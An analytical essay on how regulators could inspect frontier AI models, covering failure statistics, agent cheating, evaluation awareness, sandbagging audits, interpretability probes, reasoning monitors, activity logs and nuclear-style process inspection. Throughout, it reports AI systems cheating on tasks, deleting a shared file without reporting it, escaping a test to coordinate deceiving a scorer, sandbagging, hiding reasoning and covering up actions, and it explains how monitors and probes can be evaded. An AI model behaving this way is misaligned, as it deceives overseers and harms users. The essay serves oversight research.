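Suppose a tester runs an agent 5,000 times and finds 20 kinds of failure that each appear in a single run. Now set aside one run and treat the other 4,999 as the whole record. The run left out shows something new only if its failure appears nowhere else. Repeating this for every run gives a new kind 20 times out of 5,000, so the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about

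20/5,000 = 0.4 per cent.

At 10 million runs a day, about 40,000 would involve a kind of failure missing from the test record. Those failures might all be trivial, because the estimate covers only how often new kinds of failure appear, not how bad they are.

The answer also depends on how finely people sort the failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 users' reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI model sorted into broad categories. The rarest listed category, hidden backdoors, has 15 reports. Because no category has just one report, the formula would put the chance of a new kind of failure at zero. But 1,555 reports are labeled "other misalignment", which could cover hundreds of different problems. Although the reports are unverified, the size of that category is a good indication that nobody is close to a complete list.

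### When use differs from the test

The zero-failure bound and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that the test is a random sample of the situations the model will meet. If the model receives 10 million requests a day and 5 per cent are of a type that the tester left out, neither calculation applies to those 500,000 requests. If the model fails on 2 per cent of them, that is 10,000 failures a day, however well it did on the rest. Attackers make this worse because they look for whatever the tester left out.

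The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker shows how much models differ and how hard it is to apply a test score to real use. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

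*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

A gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 per cent a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. An inspector most needs to know whether an agent's cheating is concentrated in particular scenarios, and the average can hide this. An agent that cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4 per cent, and so does an agent that cheats 4 per cent of the time in all of them. The first agent has a specific fault that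 its developer might be able to fix.

Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so a company can't assume that Astra will cheat on 0.8 per cent of the company's own jobs. Other testers have found quite different rates. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 on tasks that involve breaking into simulated computer systems. OpenAI may have improved its models since then, or the British tasks may offer more chances to cheat. To find out why the rates differ, testers would have to run the same models on both sets of tasks.

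Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing other agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. Of those who saw a cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, and 34 per cent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat.

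In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A tester who studied agents one at a time could measure the 2 per cent rate accurately and still miss the 44 per cent rate. Interactions between agents have already mattered outside planned experiments. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board about ways to deceive the scoring program, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

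Tests can also reveal problems they were not designed to find. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It did so because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, which were meant to measure hacking skill.

### When a model recognises the test

Every test differs from real use at least in that somebody has set it up, and a model that notices this may behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the two apart by showing them 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The models' scores correspond to picking out the test from a pair of transcripts, one of each kind, between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the best in their families.

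Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures are closer to the most a model could notice than to what it notices unprompted. Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning gives a lower figure. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it 20 per cent of the time early in training and 80 per cent by the end. But in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned it less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition. The rate evidently depends a lot on the model and the test.

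Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. The researchers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well using each model's internal activity, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. The prompts that produced the most test-like internal activity were not reliably the ones where a model mentioned a test.

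It is less settled whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some cases. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

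These results are compatible. A note at the top of every prompt is a much stronger cue than a suspicion halfway through a task, and a model that sometimes mentions a test may also have suspected one when it didn't mention it. Even an effect found only "in some cases" is a problem for a licensing inspector, who doesn't know whether the licensed model is one of them.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's latest models. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's tools indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the card gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better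 or worse. The complaint is fair because 43 per cent could reflect many slightly more careful answers or a smaller number of concealed failures.

Suppose the model recognises 80 per cent of the 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 600 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/600, or 50,000 failures a day. If it recognises all 3,000, the clean result puts no limit on failures in real use. The tester usually doesn't know how many trials the model recognised.

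Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it can tell that nothing it does there will have consequences. Heidari and colleagues recount that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Secret tests and samples of real use

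Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training a model on them. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, and Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of theirs. Secrecy needs regular maintenance because answers leak and agents with web access can find them. NIST calls this problem solution contamination.

Replacing the questions regularly helps, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model's refusal rate falls from 98 to 95 per cent after a change of questions, the new ones may just be harder. The tester can check by running both sets on the same model for a while. Replacing questions doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, since a new question can still look like a test.

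Samples of real use are more promising on that point. In a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, a developer takes a recent conversation, removes the model's last reply and has a new model write a replacement. Because the requests are real, they have the same mix of languages, subjects and spelling mistakes as real use.

But replacing only the last reply leaves the older model's earlier replies in place. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages, conversations that had begun with a Claude model still looked more real to every family of models than those that had begun with a GPT or Gemini model. The developer can reduce the problem by using conversations with its own earlier models, but an outside tester may not have such conversations.

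Agents are harder to replay, because the tester has to imitate the websites, files and accounts they were using. Last month's conversations also won't include whatever users start doing next month. And rare failures still require very large samples. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would happen about ten times a day at the volume used above, but the developer would have to examine 3 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors who sampled live activity would need to examine just as many.

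### Searching for failures

If random samples rarely contain the worst failures, testers can search for them deliberately. In an automated search, a program, often another AI model, writes many prompts, keeps the ones that come closest to causing a failure and produces variations on them. People can also search for failures. Gray Swan has run 19 public competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. In its November 2026 competition, participants' attempts succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent of the time against the least resistant. Google DeepMind launched *Humanity's First Exam* alongside a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

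Searching is probably the best way to find faults that a developer can fix, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. If a search finds 40 prompts that defeat a filter in 100,000 attempts, the filter's failure rate in use isn't 0.04 per cent, because real users might send prompts like those every hour or never. For the same reason, the tester can't apply the 3/n rule when a search finds nothing. How reassuring that result is depends on how good the search was, which the tester can check by hiding known faults in a copy of the model and seeing how many the search finds.

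### Inferring what a model tends to do

Another approach is to work out what a model tends to do and why, then use that to predict its behaviour in untested situations. This would be the nearest equivalent to how reactor engineers use experiments on heated cladding to calculate what would happen in an accident they have never seen.

Suppose researchers build 60 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. They vary how much the agent would gain, how likely it is to be caught and whether its instructions forbid cheating. They fit a statistical model to the agent's behaviour in 40 scenarios and use it to predict what the agent will do in the other 20. If they predict cheating in two of those and the agent cheats in 11, their account of its tendencies is wrong. Because such predictions can clearly fail, researchers can use them to compare rival accounts and improve them, which is hard to do with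 a list of alarming anecdotes.

The method is still at an early stage. Realistic scenarios take a lot of work to build, so samples are small. Different motives can also produce the same behaviour. An agent that avoids being shut down might be trying to finish its task, or it might have judged that shutdown would hurt its user. These explanations predict different behaviour once the task is finished, so researchers need a scenario that can distinguish between them.

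A model's tendencies are also inferred from tests, so a model that recognises the scenarios may reveal only how it tends to behave when tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* presents a method for detecting changes in a model's tendencies. It describes evaluation awareness as the blind spot of any behavioural instrument, and its method measures this problem but does not remove it.

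The same paper cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues that went further. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Because they had trained in the hidden behaviour themselves, they could check whether the method revealed it. An inspector trying this on a licensed model would need access to its internals and would have no known behaviour to check the result against.

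## Looking inside the model: interpretability, written reasoning and logs

An inspector who can't rely on a model's behavior in tests can look at the activity inside the model, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and the logs of what its agents did. Developers can record all three in great detail, but an inspector can trust some of these records much more than others.

### From labelled examples to an alarm

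The simplest interpretability tool is a probe. It takes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers from one of its layers, and produces a single score for a property such as deception.

Suppose researchers collect 500 transcripts in which the model lied, perhaps because someone told it to, and 500 in which it answered honestly. A real layer produces thousands of activations for each fragment of text, but imagine there are only three. They average (3, 4, 1) for the lies and (1, 4, 2) for the honest answers. Subtracting the second set from the first gives (2, 0, −1), and these are the probe's weights. If a new transcript has activations of (2.5, 3, 1), its score is

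2 × 2.5 + 0 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 4.

The average lie scores 5 and the average honest answer scores 0, so this transcript looks more like a lie.

The researchers set the alarm threshold at the probe score that only 1 per cent of 10,000 ordinary transcripts exceed. They then test the probe on 200 lies they had held back, and it catches 180, or 90 per cent.

Suppose the developer runs this probe on a million transcripts a day and the model lies in 100 of them. The probe catches 90 of the lies and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. With a higher threshold, the probe might raise only 1,000 false alarms but catch only 60 lies. The choice of threshold therefore depends mostly on how many false alarms the staff have time to investigate.

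A probe also responds to anything else that differed between the two sets of examples. If the model lied only when told to play a character, the researchers may have built a probe that detects role-play rather than lying. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, could set off a deception probe.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

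Researchers have to decide what a probe should look for before they build it, but sparse autoencoders can turn up things they hadn't thought of. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) explains that the individual units inside a model often respond to many unrelated ideas, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Training rewards it for rebuilding the original activations accurately from as few features as possible. People or other AI models then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. For one line of a transcript, the output might be a strong "programming contest" feature and a weak "apology" feature.

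The rebuilt activations leave out a good deal. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that substituting them for the originals usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders may have improved since then, but an inspector would still want to know what the missing part contained. According to Nanda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, his team at Google DeepMind found that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but that simple probes were better at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind.

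Circuit tracing produces a diagram of how a model got from a single prompt to its answer. Researchers first train readable substitutes, called transcoders, to imitate parts of the model. They run the prompt through the substitutes, calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones, and drop the small contributions. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the diagram might lead from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Researchers can check this by replacing the "Texas" feature with "California" and seeing whether the answer changes to Sacramento.

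Researchers use transcoders because the model's own units are hard to trace. A readable feature typically combines a very large number of these units, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing features through them can produce circuits too large to work with. Transcoders are meant to avoid this, but tracing with them still takes a lot of work. nuppal's own tracing uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and needs three kinds of transcoder. An inspector would also need a new diagram for every prompt, so circuit tracing is better suited to investigating a known incident than to checking a model in general.

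### Turning internal activity into text

Some newer tools give their results in words. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, lists the concepts a model seems to represent at its middle layers. It relies on an average of how small changes in the activations affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some parts of the text corrupts this average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters and mostly ignores the clusters that give poor readings.

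A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy describes the activations at one point in a text, and the second tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, because a description that leaves out important information should make the numbers harder to recover.

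The score for this is

1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ squared error from always guessing the average).

A perfect copy scores 1, and the autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30 per cent of the error from always guessing the average. But a description can score well and still contain false statements. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that wrong details usually fit the general theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring points. Claims about the model's motives are much harder to check than claims about the prompt, which an inspector can read.

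The descriptions can still be useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. In another experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a rhyme the model was planning, then fed the difference back into the model. The rhyme changed about half the time, which is good evidence that the description had captured information the model was using.

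Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the tool takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of fragments of text for every point it describes. At 300 fragments each, describing every point in a 10,000-fragment transcript would mean writing 3 million fragments. A developer could run the tool this way for a serious incident but not for all of a model's daily use.

### Blind searches for planted flaws

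To test such tools, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI models' answers, and to conceal that it had this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three teams could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model requests.

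That is encouraging, but the result depended largely on the training data. According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments helped auditors trace the odd behaviour to the data that had caused it. An inspector might not find such data for a real flaw, since it could be very rare or not exist. Anthropic therefore repeated the game with an AI auditor that had no access to the data behind the flaw. With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of its attempts, up from less than 3 per cent with other tools alone, but it still failed most of the time.

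Taylor and colleagues, most of whom worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, made the game harder by including benign models. The aim was to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities by doing badly on a test. A red team of three or four people trained two models to sandbag and gave three others harmless but suspicious-looking habits. A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers using transcripts, prompts and probes. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models, so it classified only one of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for random guessing.

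The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the other models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. For a regulator worried about capability tests, the training result may be more useful than the classification, because a tester can remove this kind of sandbagging without detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging may be harder to train away in models that do it without having been made to.

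With five models and one blue team, luck could have played a large part. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much bigger comparison using 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation, it wrote up to 25,000 fragments of text and then made ten guesses.

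With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without reading the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, and the continuations often revealed the behaviour.

Tools that read or altered the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing. In the group that was hardest to audit, no tool of any kind improved on the chat interface by more than 2.1 points. An inspector could not know which group a real model most resembled.

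In some of the failures, the tool worked but the agent didn't follow up on its results. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

The scoring was also generous, because an investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. A licensing inspector who made ten accusations, nine of them false, would soon lose the developer's cooperation.

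### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards a complete account of how a neural network produces its behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that the team increasingly needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour and to catch it during training and use, and that it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.

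Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". A licensing law that required developers to explain fully how their models work would therefore demand something that two of the leading teams no longer treat as their main goal.

One reason Lindsey gives for the change is that people may soon learn less from reading what models write.

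### Written reasoning

Written reasoning is much easier to inspect than activations because anyone can read it, but it may not reflect what drove the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and that of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent.

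Those figures probably understate how useful written reasoning is for the most dangerous tasks. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, so it has little need to mention the hint. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down intermediate steps, those steps are likely to appear in the text. A monitor that reads them would have a good chance of noticing a plan to break into a server.

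This protection weakens as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

There is also evidence from inside the models. In a test of whether a Claude model would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, Anthropic's autoencoder showed signs of evaluation awareness in the model 16 per cent of the time, although the model never mentioned it. It showed such signs on 26 per cent of SWE-bench Verified problems and in under 1 per cent of real conversations. The tool can be wrong, but random errors alone would not produce such a large gap between tests and real use.

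Developers can also make written reasoning less reliable by training on it. In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave out the intention but often still cheated. A licence could require developers to disclose any training that rewards or penalises the content of written reasoning, so that inspectors would at least know when to trust it less.

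### Activity logs

Activity logs record the commands an agent ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent. Software outside the model can produce these logs, so they are separate evidence from the model's written reasoning. If an agent deletes a database, a well-designed log records the deletion even if the agent doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

Logs show little about why an agent acted. They can also mislead, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island, because an entry may record that the agent sent a command to copy a file but not whether the copy succeeded. Agents may also act on systems that nobody is logging. Lindsey lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among recent AI incidents, and a 2026 investigation at OpenAI involved altered records. Developers can reduce the risk of altered logs by sending each entry immediately to a separate server where the agent has no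 permission to change or delete it.

Agents produce far more log entries than people can read, so developers use AI monitors to check them for problems. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that these monitors are often built from the developer's own internal models. A monitor and an agent with the same training may miss the same problems, much as four pressure channels can share an error if a technician calibrates them all with one faulty device.

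An inspector can measure how well a monitor works by having someone carry out 100 forbidden but harmless actions and counting how many the monitor flags. If it flags 92, its miss rate for actions of that kind is about 8 per cent, give or take 5 or 6 points. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should have figures on how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and a miss rate like this would be a good one to include.

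### Testing the tools as plant instruments

A pressure gauge in a nuclear plant measures a defined quantity with a known error. Technicians calibrate it against a trusted reference. It keeps working after ordinary changes to the plant, and its reading doesn't depend on what the operators want. The table applies these requirements to the AI tools.

| Requirement | Probes and text descriptions | Written reasoning | Activity logs |
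|---|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | A probe's score is defined, but "deception" is not | No | Yes, for the actions recorded |
| Known error | Only on labelled examples | Only in experiments such as the hint test | Yes, for planted actions |
| Calibration against truth | Only on planted flaws | Only on planted influences | Yes, by checking the files and servers |
| Stability after changes | Needs a new check after further training | Training can make it less revealing | Good, if the logging software stays the same |
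| Independence | Partial | No, because the model writes it | Yes, if the agent can't alter the log |

Calibration is the hardest requirement for the tools that read a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check readings of evaluation awareness against the truth, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Instead, they checked that the readings rose on test transcripts and fell when they rewrote tests to be more realistic. This shows that the readings respond to roughly the right thing, but not how accurate they are, just as a thermometer that reads higher in summer than in winter could still be off by 10 degrees.

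Planted flaws come closer to a reference device, because the researchers know the right answer. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces inside it. A flaw that develops over months of ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find. A tool that catches 90 per cent of planted flaws could therefore catch a far smaller share of real ones, and nobody yet knows how to estimate the second rate from the first.

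A natural language autoencoder is only partly independent of the model under study, because both its halves start as copies of that model. A probe is simpler and isn't built from a copy, but a developer could make it useless by training the model until the probe stopped raising alarms. An outside body could guard against this by keeping its own probes and labelled examples secret from the people who train the model.

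A regulator could soon require several of these measures. Tamper-resistant logs and regular drills with planted actions need no scientific breakthrough. A developer could also publish each probe's false alarm and miss rates on a fixed set of examples and measure them again after every update, much as plant technicians recalibrate their sensors. But it could not show any time soon that a low probe score means the model has no harmful motive.

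### The optimists' case

Some researchers think the internals are easier to read than this suggests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses recent work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that individual units are "more interpretable than previously assumed". In one of Goodfire's experiments, removing the weakest 92 per cent of unit activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most units also seemed to have a single recognisable role. If that is right, researchers may not need a sparse autoencoder to separate the ideas. testingthewaters finds the work convincing but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' private models.

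Optimists can also argue that a tool can be useful without explaining a whole model. Nanda gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seemed almost perfectly behaved in misalignment tests. Anthropic researchers then suppressed its awareness of being tested. They subtracted the activations for a prompt about talking to a real user from those for a prompt about being tested, much as in the probe calculation above. By removing this difference from the model's activations, they could make it treat the tests as real and get more meaningful results.

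The auditing results may also understate what auditing can find. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model as their auditor, and it struggled partly because it failed to follow up good evidence. A stronger auditor might find much more with the same tools.

AI inspectors have another advantage over nuclear inspectors. They can copy the model, run the same situation a thousand times, and change one word or one internal feature to see what happens, without endangering anyone. When researchers suspected that the word "vodka" had made Claude Opus 4.6 reply in Russian, they changed it to "champagne". The model still replied in Russian, which ruled out that explanation. An inspector can often test a worrying reading from an unreliable tool this way, but a reassuring reading is harder to follow up because the inspector doesn't know which word to change.

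## Inspecting the developer's safety process instead of the model

An inspector who can't measure how dangerous a model is can still examine its developer. Process inspection means checking how the developer finds risks, records them, decides what to do about them and follows through. For example, the inspector may never know whether a filter stops every dangerous request, but can find out who last tested it, what problems they found and whether anybody fixed them.

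Nuclear regulators have inspected companies' safety processes for more than 50 years, partly because some important properties of reactors, like some of those of AI models, are hard to inspect.

### Appendix B and the weld nobody can cut open

Technicians can use an ultrasonic probe to check a finished weld in a coolant pipe for cracks, but they would have to cut the weld out and break it to measure how tough the metal is. So before work on the pipe starts, a welder makes a test piece with the same metal, equipment and settings that will be used on the pipe, and a laboratory bends and pulls it until it fails. If the test piece is strong enough, welders can use that procedure on the pipe. Inspectors then check that qualified welders followed it.

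*Appendix B to Part 50*, a section of the federal nuclear regulations that dates from 1970, sets 18 criteria for quality assurance, meaning the planned and systematic work that gives "adequate confidence" that equipment will perform. Criterion IX requires qualified people and procedures for welding and heat treatment. Under Criterion X, if inspecting a product is impossible or impractical, the company must monitor the methods, equipment and people that produce it. If neither inspection nor monitoring is enough alone, the company must do both.

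Several of the criteria concern authority. Nobody may inspect their own work. Quality assurance staff need enough independence from cost and schedule to raise problems, and direct access to managers who can act on them. A company can set hold points, where work stops until a designated representative agrees it can continue. After a significant fault, the company must repair the part, find the cause, and prevent a repeat.

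An AI developer could adopt most of this now. For instance, it could put a hold point before employees start using a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the company's review before internal deployment. The weld procedure is much harder to copy. A laboratory can break test welds until it is confident that the procedure makes strong ones, but nobody has shown that any particular training procedure makes safe models.

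The NRC may soon require less quality assurance. Its July 2026 proposal includes an appendix of "streamlined" criteria, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*.

### How the NRC checks that plants fix their problems

Appendix B requires a plant to correct its faults. NRC inspectors use procedure 71152 to check whether the company finds its problems, judges their importance correctly and fixes them. The current version, the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), took effect on 1 September.

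To assess how well a company finds faults, inspectors compare the faults they noticed themselves with the ones the company had already logged. If they keep spotting trends that the company missed, its staff are not looking hard enough. A department that reports almost nothing is also suspicious, because its threshold for reporting may be too high. To assess how well the company fixes faults, inspectors check whether it assessed the risk when it postponed a repair, and whether the completed repair solved the original problem.

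Some problems develop too slowly to show up in a single year, so inspectors go back at least five years for part of their sample. One subject the manual suggests is boric acid deposits, which staff at Davis-Besse kept cleaning up without finding the source. Inspectors also look twice a year for signs that a plant's staff are getting used to its faults, such as repeated repairs, decisions to use a defective part as it is, and engineers relaxing acceptance criteria.

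The 2026 redesign reduced the largest part of this work. Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023), a team visited every two years for about 250 hours. Obadina and Siwy explain in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that the commissioners cut the team from four people to two and narrowed its scope from four areas to one, the corrective action programme. The first version of the new visit took 105 to 121 hours every three years. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-038* (2026) shortened it to one week, or 64 to 81 hours.

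Inspectors now follow up at least seven individual problems each year instead of four, which makes up for some of the loss. The yearly total for trend reviews, follow-ups and the team visit still falls by about a third, from about 220 hours to about 145, using the middle of each range for a two-reactor site. Inspectors also have to review the company's response to any white finding it discovered itself, which is sensible because those findings no longer move a plant out of column 1 of the action matrix.

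The areas the team dropped are now optional subjects for the yearly follow-ups. One of them is whether employees fear retaliation for raising safety concerns. Making this subject optional is odd, because all the other checks depend on people writing problems down.

### What an inspector would read at an AI developer

The large AI developers already have most of the equivalent records. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. In a risk report, the company argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The table lists the records an inspector might ask for and what to look for in them.

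| Subject | Records | What the inspector would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Every version of the policy, with the reasons for each change | Did the company relax a threshold just as a model was approaching it? |
| Risk reports | Public and private versions, and the data behind them | Does the evidence support the conclusion, and did the public version leave out any doubts? |
| Test protocols | Plans dated before the tests, and complete results | Did staff run the tests they had planned and report the bad results? |
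| Release decisions | Minutes and approvals for internal use and public release | Who could have stopped the release, and what did they know at the time? |
| Dissent | Written objections, anonymous reports and the replies | Did anyone with authority respond, and what happened to the person who objected? |
| Security | Access logs for the weights, and results of staged break-ins | Who can copy the weights, and how soon would the company notice a theft? |
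| Overdue fixes | The log of known problems, with due dates and postponements | Who approved each delay, and what protected users in the meantime? |

The dates of safety decisions matter as much as the documents that record them. Suppose a tester reports in March that a filter misses requests written in Urdu. An engineer rates the problem as minor and promises a fix by May, then postpones it twice. In July the company releases a new model behind the same filter. Each decision might look reasonable by itself, but an inspector who puts them in date order can ask whether the people who approved the July release knew about the March report.

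An inspector can also retest a random sample of the problems that the log marks as fixed. If the log has 400 of these and six of the 40 retested still occur, that suggests about 15 per cent of the company's fixes don't work. With a sample that small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 30 per cent, but even 6 per cent would be worth asking the company about.

Changes to the safety framework need particular care. The contents page of Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for both automating AI research and developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Changing a threshold is like revising a reactor's acceptance criteria, so an inspector would want to see the measurements the company had when it made the change. The developer may have good reasons for it, since early thresholds were often vague, and the new version may be stricter.

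### The argument for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should focus mainly on large developers and their activities as a whole, and less on particular models or uses.

Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about how a law decides which models it covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, which was better at coding than many frontier models and almost certainly below that threshold. Much of its ability came from a training method that used relatively little computing power and from extra computation when answering. Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for instance, whether a company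 should count failed training runs or the computation another model used to write the training data.

A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous properties, but that would give developers a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development. Spending is easier to check, and it changes more slowly than the models do.

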